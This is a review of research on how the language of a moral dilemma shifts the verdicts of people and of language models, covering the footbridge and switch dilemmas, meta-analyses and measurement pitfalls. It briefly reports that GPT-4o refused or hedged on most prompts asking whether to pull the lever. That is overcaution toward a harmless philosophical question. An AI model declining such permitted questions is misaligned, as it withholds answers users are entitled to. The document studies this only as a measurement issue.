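# How the language of a moral dilemma changes the verdicts of people and language models

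## Moral dilemmas in a second language and in a multilingual model

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one person would save several others. Philosophers use such cases to compare moral theories, and psychologists use them to study how people make moral judgments. In the footbridge dilemma, one of the best known, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track. Someone standing on a footbridge above the track can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off the bridge into its path. The question is whether that person should kill the stranger to save the five.

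*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) found that 19% of native Spanish speakers who read this dilemma in Spanish chose to push, compared with 47% of those who read it in English, their foreign language. Psychologists call this change the foreign-language effect.

The same two texts can also be given to a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue or answer a piece of writing. Its verdict may also differ between Spanish and English. In a more everyday dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she first takes a paternity test. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) reports that a model condemned the parents when it judged the story in English and sided with them when it judged a Chinese translation.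 Several quite different causes could produce this pair of answers, and the answers alone do not show which one did, or whether the foreign-language effect is at work.

### The switch and footbridge dilemmas

The footbridge dilemma belongs to a family of trolley problems that goes back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. It is usually paired with the switch dilemma, in which a bystander can divert a trolley heading for five people onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. The numbers are the same in both cases, yet most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the stranger. Philosophers often point out that the person on the side track dies as a side effect, whereas the stranger's body is the means of stopping the trolley. Psychologists tend to stress that pushing someone to his death is much harder to imagine doing. Under either explanation,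 comparing the two dilemmas can help show what a change of language affects. If it changes how much people care about the number of lives, both verdicts should change, but if it changes their resistance to a particular kind of harm, the effect should appear mainly in the footbridge dilemma.

A permissive verdict is a verdict that the sacrifice is acceptable. Much of the literature calls such verdicts "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, counting everyone's interests equally. But permissive verdicts may not reflect impartial concern for everyone. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really* (Himmelreich, 2026) cites experiments by Kahane and colleagues in which permissive answers could go together with egocentric or even antisocial attitudes. Some people may accept the sacrifice because the stranger's death troubles them less than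 it troubles others.

Another problem with reading a yes as a commitment is that the choice to push or not shows only which consideration was stronger. Dias Costa (2026) argues in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational* that a second language weakens both concern for outcomes and resistance to causing harm, but weakens the resistance more. On that account, more people say yes in a second language even though they don't care more about the five.

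The wording of the question can also affect a model's verdict. Himmelreich asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, about the footbridge dilemma in four ways. The model answered yes at most 7% of the time when asked "Should I push?", but 92% of the time when asked whether pushing is "morally permissible". These answers don't contradict each other, since one can think an act permissible without advising it. Still, the result shows how much a model's answer can depend on a word that a translator has to replace.

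### How a model comes to answer in many languages

Developers usually train a single model on several languages rather than building one for each. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents, and it uses the same learned parameters for every language. The languages' shares of this text are very uneven. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *One Model, Many Morals* that most leading models learn mainly from English. English is then the model's dominant language. A model can still become usable in languages that supply only a small part of its text, because some of what it learns in one language carries over to others. OLMo 2, whose training text is open to inspection, is primarily an English model, but it answered moral dilemmas in all six languages in which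 Farid and colleagues prompted it.

After pretraining, a language model can continue text but does not reliably give helpful or acceptable answers. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then, commonly, on preference data. To collect this data, they have people or another model pick the better of two answers to the same question. They can use these choices to train a reward model, whose scores are meant to predict how much the raters would like an answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Some methods train the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model.

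During this later training, a model learns much of how to handle moral questions, including when to commit to an answer, when to hedge and when to decline. If most of the preference data is in English, these habits may carry over imperfectly to other languages. A model could lean toward much the same verdict on the footbridge dilemma in English and Hindi but decline to answer in only one of them.

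### How researchers read a verdict

Most experiments require the model to answer yes or no, or to pick from a short list. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, offered "should", "shouldn't" and "can't decide", and rotated the order of the options because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote the start of the model's answer, up to the words "it should save", so that the model had little left to do but name one of two groups. This gets an answer from a model that tends to avoid choosing, but it also hides that tendency.

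A rating scale picks up differences too small to turn a yes into a no. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience* (2026) uses one to compare average acceptability ratings across nine languages. Free-text answers are closest to ordinary use, but a person or another program has to decide what the verdict was.

Studies should count refusals separately from "no" answers, because a model that often refuses can appear to take a strict moral stance. Himmelreich put the switch dilemma to GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024, with the question "Should I pull the lever?" Only 14% of the answers were yes, and 69% were refusals or gave no clear verdict. When the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was permissible, or described the scene in full, 99% to 100% of the answers were yes.

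Leaving refusals out can also distort the comparison between languages. If a model gives 50 yeses and 50 noes in English, and 40 yeses, 20 noes and 40 refusals in Hindi, the permissive share of its clear answers is 50% in English and 67% in Hindi, even though it said yes less often in Hindi. It is safest to report all the categories for each language.

Two of Himmelreich's observations are further reasons for caution. GPT-4o-mini kept answering yes to the switch dilemma even after he reversed what yes and no meant, so at least some of its yeses were not verdicts. GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to an identical prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with no change in the model's version number. Anyone who collects English answers one week and Chinese answers the next could mistake such a change for an effect of language.

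### Four possible causes of a change between languages

A translation artifact is a change of verdict caused by a difference in meaning, tone or wording between the two versions of a dilemma. Translating "permissible" with a word closer to "legal" changes the question, and using a milder verb for "push" describes a gentler act. The model may then be applying the same standard to both versions even though its verdicts differ.

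A model could also pick up cultural differences from its training text, since people who write in different languages may disagree about duty, family or authority. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience* examines the possibility that text from societies with weaker public institutions carries different assumptions about those institutions, using languages that range from Danish to Bengali. If it does, verdicts should differ more between languages for some kinds of story than for others, depending on what information the story gives about the institutions involved.

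A simpler and often plausible explanation is that the model has a weak command of the language. It may misread the case, lose track of the instruction or fall back on a habitual answer. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4 dilemmas and an explicit moral policy for resolving them, so that each had an expected answer. GPT-4 gave that answer 93% of the time in English and 63% in Hindi. Farid and colleagues tested newer open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and these still matched native speakers' majority judgments least well in Hindi.

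Finally, a model might show an analogue of the foreign-language effect, becoming more permissive in any language other than its dominant one. This could happen even if the model has no emotions, because the associations that make pushing a stranger look wrong might be weaker in languages it has learned less from. This mechanism is a conjecture, and a similar pattern of verdicts would not confirm it.

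The four causes predict different things:

| Cause | Direction of the change | Dilemmas affected | Languages affected | After a new translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation artifact | Either way, depending on the wording | Those in which the wording shifted | Any | Usually disappears |
| Cultural differences in the training text | Toward the judgments of the language's speakers | Those on which communities disagree | Those whose speakers judge differently | Remains |
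| Weak command of the language | Toward chance, a habitual answer or a refusal | Both switch and footbridge, and non-moral tasks too | Mainly those with little training text | Mostly remains |
| Analogue of the foreign-language effect | More permissive | Footbridge much more than switch | Any except the dominant language | Remains |

These are tendencies, and more than one cause can operate at once. A new translation can repeat the old mistake if the language has no neutral equivalent for a word. Weak command of a language and the analogue of the human effect are the hardest causes to tell apart, because the languages a model handles badly are nearly always ones other than its dominant language.

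The switch dilemma helps distinguish a human-like language effect from random answering. If a model accepts the footbridge sacrifice 20% of the time in English and the switch sacrifice 80% of the time, random answering in a weaker language will pull both figures toward 50%. A human-like effect should raise the footbridge figure and leave the switch figure about the same. In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, 81% of people chose to divert the trolley in their native language and 80% in a foreign one.

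The footbridge dilemma alone cannot show whether a model has a human-like language effect, particularly if the model never endorses pushing in English. GPT-4o, for example, gave no permissive footbridge answers under any of Himmelreich's four wordings. When the English rate is zero, the rate in another language can only be the same or higher, so an increase could come from either noise or a human-like effect.

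### What else changes when the language changes

The main disanalogy between the two kinds of experiment concerns upbringing. In their first experiment, Costa and colleagues took people who shared a native language and a foreign language and assigned them at random to read the dilemma in one or the other. A Korean student who read it in English had, on average, the same sort of childhood, schooling and moral education as one who read it in Korean. Those differences were balanced between the groups, so they could not easily explain a difference in verdicts. (The second experiment was less tidy, since whole classrooms worked in the same language.)

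Even with random assignment, reading in Spanish might bring to mind norms that a student associates with Spanish-speaking countries. To check this, Costa and colleagues tested Spanish and English in both directions. Native Spanish speakers were more permissive in English, and native English speakers were more permissive in Spanish, by 40% to 18%. A norm attached to one of the languages would have made both groups more permissive in the same language.

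A person's upbringing stays the same when the language of a dilemma changes. A model learned from text in all of its languages, so changing the prompt language may also change which culture's text its answer draws on. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, shows a similar effect for facts. For most languages, models did better on questions of local interest when asked in the local language.

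For moral answers, the closest evidence comes from Farid and colleagues, who searched OLMo 2's training data for passages that shared strings of words with its answers. When they could trace a passage to a web source, the source was in the same language as the answer about 97% of the time for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. A search for strings from a Chinese answer will mostly find Chinese text, so the sources' regions are more informative than their languages. Sources for English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers came mostly from the corresponding cultural region, but a much larger share of those for Arabic and Spanish answers had no clear regional origin.

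This makes a cultural explanation possible but does not establish it. Farid and colleagues caution that a matching passage may not have caused the judgment, and only about 3% of the text in the English answers matched the passages word for word. They also found that the models' written reasoning was broadly similar across languages, and that verdicts corresponded only inconsistently to values measured among speakers.

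The design used in human studies is also hard to copy with models. It would be worth testing whether a mainly English model and a mainly Chinese one each become more permissive in the other's language. But the models would usually also differ in their developers, preference data and refusal rules, which no experimenter assigned at random.

Testing starts with the human findings, because the size and cause of the effect in people determine what a human-like pattern in a model would look like. The easiest checks on the model are to retranslate the dilemmas and to measure a paraphrase baseline, which is how often verdicts flip between two wordings in the same language. If verdicts still change between languages more often than this baseline, the next step is to vary the language of the dilemma separately from the language in which the model writes its reasoning. Comparing the model's verdicts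 with native speakers' judgments can then show whether the model has moved closer to those speakers or just become less reliable. Testing for the human effect makes sense only after these steps, on whatever change is still unexplained. The result matters to anyone who collects moral feedback in several languages, because a bad translation and a real disagreement between communities need different remedies.

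## How large the second-language effect is in people

Costa and colleagues found a rise from 19% to 47% among native Spanish speakers, which is the best-known result in this literature and one of the largest. Later pooled estimates put the average effect on the footbridge dilemma at about half that size or less. For the switch dilemma, the effect is close to zero when people answer yes or no.

### The two experiments of 2014

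In their first experiment, Costa and colleagues gave 317 people a packet with the footbridge dilemma and a cartoon of the scene. These people had started learning the foreign language at about 14 and, on average, rated their reading at 3.1 out of 5. The researchers translated the materials from English and then translated them back to check that the versions matched. In the second experiment, 725 students judged both the footbridge and the switch dilemma, without pictures and in varying order. The shares who chose to push were:

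| Native language and foreign language | People | Native | Foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: Korean and English | 80 | 0% | 7.5% |
| Experiment 1: English and Spanish | 112 | 28% | 44% |
| Experiment 1: English and French | 107 | 20% | 33% |
| Experiment 1: Spanish or English, and Hebrew | 18 | 10% | 75% |
| Experiment 1: all | 317 | 20% | 33% |
| Experiment 2: Spanish and English | 397 | 19% | 47% |
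| Experiment 2: English and Spanish | 328 | 18% | 40% |
| Experiment 2: all | 725 | 18% | 44% |

All the differences in the table are in the same direction, but some are based on very few people. The Hebrew percentages are consistent with one person out of ten and six out of eight. Without that group, the overall rise in the first experiment is from 21% to 31%. The average difference is 13 points, but with samples of this size the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 23 points.

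The randomization also has a small flaw. The paper mentions a comprehension check only in the foreign-language packet, and the researchers excluded 41 people for failing to understand the scenario. If only one group took the check, these exclusions removed careless or confused readers from that group alone.

The second experiment found a difference twice as large. It was highly significant, but the test overstates the certainty because it treated the 725 students as independent. Each class worked in a single language, and with 10 to 50 students per class, there were only about 15 to 70 classes. Students in one class often share a subject and a teacher, so their answers may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to language.

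The switch dilemma showed no effect. Costa and colleagues concede that this could partly be a ceiling effect, since about four in five people already accepted the sacrifice in their native language.

### Turning an effect size into percentage points

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. Some studies of moral judgment ask for a yes or no and others for a rating, so the results first need a common unit. The usual choice is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. (The full formula adds a minor correction for small samples.)

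For yes-or-no answers, the average is the share p who say yes, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the second experiment of 2014, the standard deviations were 0.38 for the native language and 0.50 for the foreign one, or about 0.44 combined. The shares differed by 0.26, so g = 0.26 / 0.44 = 0.59. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, list g as 0.585 for the same experiment, so they evidently used this conversion.

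An effect size can also be converted back into percentages. Zhu and colleagues estimate a g of 0.32 for personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, where someone has to harm the victim directly. Suppose 20% of people would push when asked in their native language. The combined standard deviation is then about 0.44, and 0.32 × 0.44 is 0.14, so about 34% would push when asked in a foreign language. Another common formula, based on the odds of a yes, gives 31%. From a 20% baseline, a g of 0.32 thus means a rise of roughly 11 to 14 percentage points in the footbridge dilemma.

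### What the four meta-analyses found

Zhu and colleagues pooled 97 effects from 46 samples, with 9,672 participants, and found an overall effect size (g) of 0.23. For personal dilemmas, the 95% confidence interval was 0.22 to 0.41, which would raise a share of 20% by about 10 to 18 points. For impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch case, the effect size was 0.11, which would raise a share of 80% to about 84%.

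Zhu and colleagues report no effect in impersonal dilemmas in their abstract, but the interval in their table is 0.03 to 0.20, which excludes zero. The small average effect comes mainly from studies that used rating scales, where g was 0.27. In studies with yes-or-no answers, g was 0.05 and the interval included zero. A second language may therefore make people slightly more comfortable with diverting the trolley without changing many of their decisions.

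*The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) pooled 38 experiments on moral decisions and also found that people were more willing to accept harm in a foreign language. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) quotes the pooled estimate from that study as 0.22, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.30. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) looked only at yes-or-no answers and confirmed the effect in personal dilemmas.

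*Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest of the four. It covers 91 experiments, about a fifth of which concerned risky choices instead of moral dilemmas. It reports an odds ratio of 1.34, which means the odds of a permissive verdict, or of the less biased choice in a risk problem, were 34% higher in the second language. An increase of that size would raise a starting share of 20% to 25%. The difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas was not significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the clearer difference that Zhu and colleagues found.

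The next table puts these figures on one scale. It also includes an early meta-analysis of the footbridge dilemma by Janet Geipel and colleagues, which Nadarevic and colleagues cite.

| Estimate | Effect size | Share who push in the second language, if 20% push in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge dilemma, early studies (Geipel and colleagues) | 0.52 | 43% |
| Personal dilemmas (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.32 | 34% |
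| All moral judgments (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.23 | 30% |
| Moral decisions (Circi and colleagues) | 0.22 | 29% |
| Moral dilemmas and risk problems (Del Maschio and colleagues) | odds ratio 1.34 | 25% |

The meta-analyses draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. At least one meta-analysis, cited in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, gives a lower estimate. The effect was significant only for personal dilemmas and fell below the conventional benchmark for a small effect.

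Publication bias could make all these figures too high, because studies that found no effect will be missing if journals prefer positive results. Del Maschio and colleagues included only peer-reviewed articles in English. They used Egger's test to check whether smaller studies tend to report larger effects, and the result was not significant. But they noticed that the less precise studies with no effect, or an opposite one, were "completely missing" from their plot. They think differences between the studies may explain this, which is possible, but the test does not rule out publication bias. Zhu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by including three Chinese master's theses, whose estimates ranged from −0.29 to 1.18.

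Both data tables also seem to contain errors. Del Maschio and colleagues appear to have reversed the counts from the 2014 footbridge experiments, listing people who pushed as people who refused. If they used the counts as printed, their pooled estimate is somewhat too low. Zhu and colleagues list the second 2014 experiment once as a whole and again split by native language, which gives a large effect extra weight. They also put a minus sign on a positive Swedish–French result. Correcting these errors probably wouldn't change the overall conclusion, but anyone who needs an exact figure would need to recompute it from the original papers.

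The variation between studies matters more for someone planning a new experiment. Del Maschio and colleagues give a prediction interval of 0.29 to 6.11 for the odds ratio, which is the range in which the effect in a comparable new study should fall. With a starting share of 20%, that range corresponds to shares between 7% and 60%. By a rough calculation, the interval also implies that about a third of comparable studies would have a true effect in the opposite direction. Del Maschio and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they conclude that the great majority of similar studies should find the effect.

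### The German–English studies and later work

Nadarevic and colleagues present the most direct challenge, in two preregistered studies with native German speakers. They recorded their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because of the result it gives.

In the first study, 64 people each judged 32 dilemmas in either German or English. The dilemmas were eight stories in four versions each, and only one version of each story was a standard sacrificial dilemma or a similar moral conflict. In the footbridge dilemma, six of the 36 people who answered in German (17%) found pushing appropriate, compared with one of the 28 who answered in English (4%). This is the opposite of the expected direction, but the numbers are too small to mean much. Across all eight stories, permissive verdicts were slightly but not significantly more common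 in German.

In the larger second study, 505 people each judged four dilemmas online. Only 124 of them saw the standard versions; the others saw variants designed to separate the components of a judgment. Among these 124, 19% accepted pushing in German and 24% in English. The only significant difference was in a dilemma about torturing a suspected kidnapper to find missing children, where 54% accepted the torture in German and 72% in English.

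A 5-point difference in such a small group is compatible both with no effect and with the 11 to 14 points estimated for personal dilemmas. A study needs about 240 people in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 31%. The combined result for the four dilemmas is more informative, because its confidence interval extends to a g of about 0.28. That is compatible with a small effect but hard to reconcile with the early estimate of 0.52. Nadarevic and colleagues conclude that any effect must be small, fragile or dependent on context, and they list seven other papers that also failed to find it.

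Later studies have focused more on who shows the effect, and why, than on its size. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, extended the research to Russian speakers reading English and concluded that proficiency and comprehension both matter. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, published in 2026, measured confidence. People felt less sure of their answers in a foreign language, and the drop in their immediate sense of being right did not differ significantly between personal and impersonal dilemmas. This suggests that a second language can affect how people experience the switch dilemma even when their verdict stays the same, though it doesn't establish how often the language changes a decision.

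### Why the early estimates were larger

Part of the explanation is that early studies relied heavily on the footbridge dilemma, which turned out to be the most favourable for finding an effect. Nadarevic and colleagues describe an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which Chinese speakers judged 39 dilemmas in Chinese or English. Language had no effect overall, but it did affect verdicts on the footbridge dilemma. Pooling many kinds of dilemma therefore lowers the average effect even if the footbridge effect stays the same.

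Small samples probably also inflated the figures. Some early experiments had fewer than 40 people per language. With samples that small, and 20% of people choosing to push in their native language, a difference would have to reach about 20 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 12 points, most such experiments would produce no significant result, and those that did would overstate the effect. If the early literature consisted mostly of significant results, it would therefore show a large effect until bigger studies appeared.

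The mix of participants also changed. Many in the early studies had learned a foreign language at school and read it only moderately well, whereas later studies included Dutch, Swedish and German speakers, whose English is often very good.

Nadarevic and colleagues suggest that the number of dilemmas may also matter. Someone who reads a single story about pushing a stranger may react strongly to it in their native language, but after a dozen such stories the reaction may fade, leaving less for a second language to weaken. Several of the studies that found no effect used long series of dilemmas. Nadarevic and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is speculative. A simple experiment that varied the number of dilemmas could test it.

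### Who shows the effect

The meta-analyses disagree about whether proficiency matters. Stankovic et al. found fewer permissive verdicts among people who rated themselves better at reading the foreign language, which is the skill a written dilemma requires. Circi et al. and Del Maschio et al. found no influence of proficiency, but these null results are weak evidence. As Del Maschio et al. point out, both analyses could compare only the average proficiency of each sample, which hides differences between individuals. The underlying studies also relied mostly on self-ratings, on differing scales.

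Comparisons within studies tend to suggest that proficiency influences verdicts. When Costa and colleagues divided their second sample by self-rated proficiency, using the second language increased pushing by 32 points in the weaker half and 20 points in the stronger half. They made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is suggestive at best. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a systematic review of 57 studies, concludes that proficiency affects verdicts in personal dilemmas but rarely in impersonal ones.

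In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel and colleagues report an often-cited correlation of −0.22 between proficiency and endorsing the footbridge sacrifice. This correlation is less useful than it seems, because they gave everyone in the native-language group the highest possible proficiency score. It therefore partly repeats the finding that people are more permissive in a foreign language.

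Even if proficiency reliably influenced verdicts, this could be because weak readers answer more randomly. In the German–English studies, Nadarevic and colleagues tested vocabulary and comprehension directly. Participants who read in English knew the language less well than the others knew German, but understood the stories about equally well. Imperfect command of a language was not enough to produce a clear effect in people like these.

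Similarity between the two languages may explain that result. Circi and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 for dissimilar pairs, such as English and Spanish, and 0.06 for similar pairs, such as English and German, according to figures quoted by Nadarevic and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues found almost no difference between languages of the same family (0.23) and languages of different families (0.21), but they counted English and Spanish as the same family. The two analyses don't really contradict each other, because they grouped the languages differently.

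Dylman and Champoux-Larsson compared English and French as foreign languages for Swedish speakers. In the counts given by Del Maschio and colleagues, 14% pushed in Swedish and 15% in English, while with French as the foreign language the share rose from 13% to 31%. Swedish is much closer to English than to French, but the participants also read French less well, so similarity and proficiency are hard to separate here. It is also unclear why similarity itself should matter if proficiency does not. Susanne Brouwer found the effect when Dutch speakers with good English listened to the dilemmas, but not when they read them. The effect can therefore occur between similar languages, and the difference between the languages may matter more in speech.

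For early bilinguals, neither language is foreign in the usual sense. Miozzo and colleagues tested people in northern Italy who had spoken both Italian and a regional language since childhood. In the largest experiment, with 860 people, 15% chose to push in Italian and 30% in Bergamasque, according to counts in Del Maschio and colleagues. The participants rated their Bergamasque at 8.1 out of 10, so they had little trouble understanding it.

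One interpretation is that people become more permissive in any language that is not their dominant one, even if they learned it at home. Italian is the language of school and most public life, while the regional languages are used more narrowly. That narrower use could itself explain the results, since a serious question about killing may seem odd, or less serious, in a language associated with family and friends. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, a 2024 study, compared Venetian and English among Italian speakers to test whether regional and foreign languages work in the same way. The answer depends on which components of a judgment each language changes. The Italian results show at least that the effect does not require learning a language late and in a classroom.

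### A defensible estimate

When adults read the footbridge dilemma in a second language they know moderately well, a reasonable estimate is that the share of permissive verdicts rises by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 20% to 30%. An average effect anywhere from 5 to 15 points is plausible, and publication bias is a reason to favour the lower half of that range. For yes-or-no verdicts on the switch dilemma, the best estimate is a change of a few points at most, and possibly none.

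The effect seems most likely in personal dilemmas, among people who read the second language less fluently, and when the two languages are not closely related. Good evidence supports the first condition, but the other two are still disputed. A single experiment with a hundred people could easily miss the effect or estimate it at twice its true size.

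## What a second language changes in human judgment

A second language makes people somewhat more willing to push the stranger off the footbridge, but it hardly changes their verdicts on the switch dilemma. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations. Costa and colleagues argue that a foreign language carries less emotion, so the thought of pushing someone to his death is less repellent. *The Moral Foreign-Language Effect*, an early paper, proposes that thinking in a foreign language prompts more systematic reasoning, which could lead people to give more weight to the number of lives saved. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel and colleagues suggest that social and moral rules come to mind less readily in a foreign language. The fourth explanation is that some people may not understand the text well enough and guess.

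### Could people be guessing?

Suppose a share g of people reading in a foreign language pick yes or no at random, and the rest answer as they would in their native language. If the permissive rate in their native language is p, the rate in the foreign language will be (1 − g)p + 0.5g.

In the first experiment by Costa and colleagues, the share of people willing to push the man off the footbridge rose from 20% to 33% when the dilemma was in a second language. Random guessing would produce that rise if 43% of people guessed (0.13 / 0.30), but the same amount of guessing would also lower an 80% rate of pulling the switch to 67%.

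That experiment did not include the switch dilemma, but the second one did. Its footbridge effect was larger, so explaining it would require even more guessing. For guessing to raise the footbridge rate from 18% to 44%, g would have to be 0.81, which would also lower the switch rate from 81% to 56%. The actual switch rate was 80%.

The switch dilemma is a useful check for guessing only if the native-language rate is well away from 50%. In two of the studies by Geipel and colleagues, people accepted the switch sacrifice 54% and 57% of the time in their native language, so guessing would have barely changed the rate. The questionnaires also contained another check, a question with no moral content about whether to take a train that is sure to arrive in time for a meeting or a bus that is sometimes hours late. The text is nearly as long as the footbridge story, and almost everyone chose the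 train.

| Experiment | Footbridge, native to foreign | Guessing needed (g) | Check question | Native rate | Foreign rate if people guessed | Actual foreign rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, second experiment | 18% to 44% | 0.81 | Switch dilemma | 81% | 56% | 80% |
| Geipel and colleagues, Italian speakers | 13% to 40% | 0.73 | Train or bus | 87% | 60% | 92% |
| Geipel and colleagues, Chinese speakers | 10% to 22% | 0.31 | Train or bus | 94% | 80% | 94% |

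Guessing could explain part of the effect, but not all of it. The data from Costa and colleagues are barely compatible with a true fall of about 7 points on the switch dilemma. A fall that large would mean that 23% of people guessed, which would account for about 7 of the 26 points by which pushing increased. Costa and colleagues also gave some participants three short reasoning puzzles, and 60% of those working in the foreign language solved at least one, compared with 47% in the native language. People who could not follow the text would be unlikely to do better.

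The train question does not rule out a habit of saying yes in the foreign language, because yes is the sensible answer to it. If a share h of people said yes to everything, a permissive rate of p would rise to p + h(1 − p). For the Italian speakers, an h of 0.31 would explain the footbridge result, and it also predicts rates of 68% for the switch dilemma and 91% for the train, close to the actual 68% and 92%. But in the second experiment by Costa and colleagues, the same method predicts a switch rate of 87%, and the actual rate was 80%. A habit of saying yes is therefore a poor general explanation, but it could produce the results of an individual study.

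### Weaker emotion and forgotten rules

Geipel and colleagues tested the emotional explanation on 152 Chinese students, who read the dilemmas in Chinese or English and rated how upset, worried and sad each one made them. Average distress on a seven-point scale was 5.38 in Chinese and 4.88 in English, so the foreign language weakened emotion, as Costa and colleagues had assumed.

Distress fell by about the same amount in both dilemmas, but only the footbridge verdicts changed. Geipel and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They tested whether English made people less distressed and whether less distressed people were more permissive. English raised the permissibility rating of pushing by 1.41 points on a seven-point scale. The confidence interval for the part that passed through distress ran from −0.085 to 0.109,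 so even at the upper end, distress explained less than a tenth of the effect.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the emotional explanation, but the distress ratings have weaknesses. The students gave them after their verdicts, and rated the switch dilemma as more distressing than the footbridge dilemma. The ratings may therefore reflect sadness about the deaths more than horror at the act of pushing. Kirova and colleagues cite a later study that measured emotion by the words people used to justify their decisions. People used strongly emotional words more often in their native language, and in highly emotional dilemmas these words did help explain the difference in verdicts.

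Geipel and colleagues prefer the explanation based on rules. Many of the rules people learn prohibit particular acts, such as pushing others or keeping what isn't theirs, but nobody learns a rule against flipping switches. People recall memories more easily in the language in which they formed them, so they may recall fewer of these prohibitions when using a foreign language. The effect should then appear wherever an act breaks a familiar rule, even if no lives are at stake.

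They proposed this explanation after a study of 72 German speakers that mainly tested whether the effect is limited to personal dilemmas. In one impersonal case, a person short of money finds a rich man's wallet and considers keeping the cash. The average permissibility rating was 1.90 in German and 2.42 in English. Greater concern for the common good cannot explain the higher rating in English, since keeping the money benefits only the finder. The result fits the rule explanation, but it is not an independent test, because they proposed that explanation partly in response to it.

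Geipel and colleagues also report that language had no effect on a dilemma about smothering a crying baby to save a group of hiding villagers. They suggest that people in both languages noticed that the baby would die anyway. But ratings in the foreign language rose by 0.45 points for the baby and 0.52 for the wallet, and the language effect did not differ significantly between the dilemmas, so this is only weak evidence that language affected the two dilemmas differently. Ratings of two non-moral questions also rose by 0.37 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance but suggests that some people may give higher ratings in a foreign language whatever the question.

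Research on everyday behaviour better supports the idea that people give rules less weight in a foreign language. According to the review *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), people using a foreign language judge acts such as jumping a queue or cleaning a toilet with the national flag less harshly. They also find harmful lies more acceptable and white lies less acceptable. A habit of saying yes, or a general leniency, should have made both kinds of lie more acceptable. Giving rules less weight would explain both changes, because harmful lies break a rule and white lies follow the rules of politeness.

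Another possible explanation is that people reading a dilemma in a foreign language picture the victims as foreigners and care less about them. Geipel and colleagues point to an earlier study of everyday transgressions that found the language effect even though participants knew the characters were from their own country.

### Separating resistance to harm from concern for outcomes

None of this shows whether using a foreign language also makes people care more about outcomes, as the deliberation explanation implies. A verdict on a standard dilemma can't show this, because accepting the sacrifice always means both saving more people and harming someone.

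Process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski adapted to moral dilemmas, avoids this problem by using two versions of each story. In one pair, a police officer considers torturing a suspect to find hidden bombs, which could injure many people in one version but would only spray nearby objects with paint in the other. Someone following a rule against torture would reject it in both versions, whereas someone judging by outcomes would favour it only when people could be injured.

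Let R_c be the rate at which people reject harm when it does not maximize good outcomes, and R_i the rate at which they reject it when it does. The method assumes that outcomes decide a person's answer with probability U. If outcomes don't decide it, the person rejects the harm, whatever its benefits, with probability D. (The letters stand for "utilitarian" and "deontological", the philosophers' term for a morality of duties and rules.) This gives two equations:

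R_c = U + (1 − U)D

R_i = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U = R_c − R_i, and rearranging the second gives D = R_i / (1 − U).

Suppose that, in their native language, people reject harm 88% of the time when it isn't worth it and 48% of the time when it is. Then U = 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.40, and D = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80. In a foreign language, the two rejection rates fall to 79% and 39%, so U is still 0.40 but D falls to 0.39 / 0.60 = 0.65. The permissive rate on the standard dilemmas, 1 − R_i, rises from 52% to 61%, although people care about outcomes as much as before.

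The table compares this case with two others, also invented:

| Case | R_c | R_i | Permissive rate | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 0.88 | 0.48 | 52% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Foreign language: less resistance to harm | 0.79 | 0.39 | 61% | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Foreign language: more concern for outcomes | 0.90 | 0.39 | 61% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Foreign language: a quarter of people guess | 0.785 | 0.485 | 51.5% | 0.30 | 0.69 |

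Less resistance to harm and more concern for outcomes produce the same permissive rate in standard dilemmas, so a researcher who used only those dilemmas could not tell them apart. But they have opposite effects on R_c. People who have become less resistant to harm also accept more harm that achieves little, while people more concerned about outcomes accept less of it.

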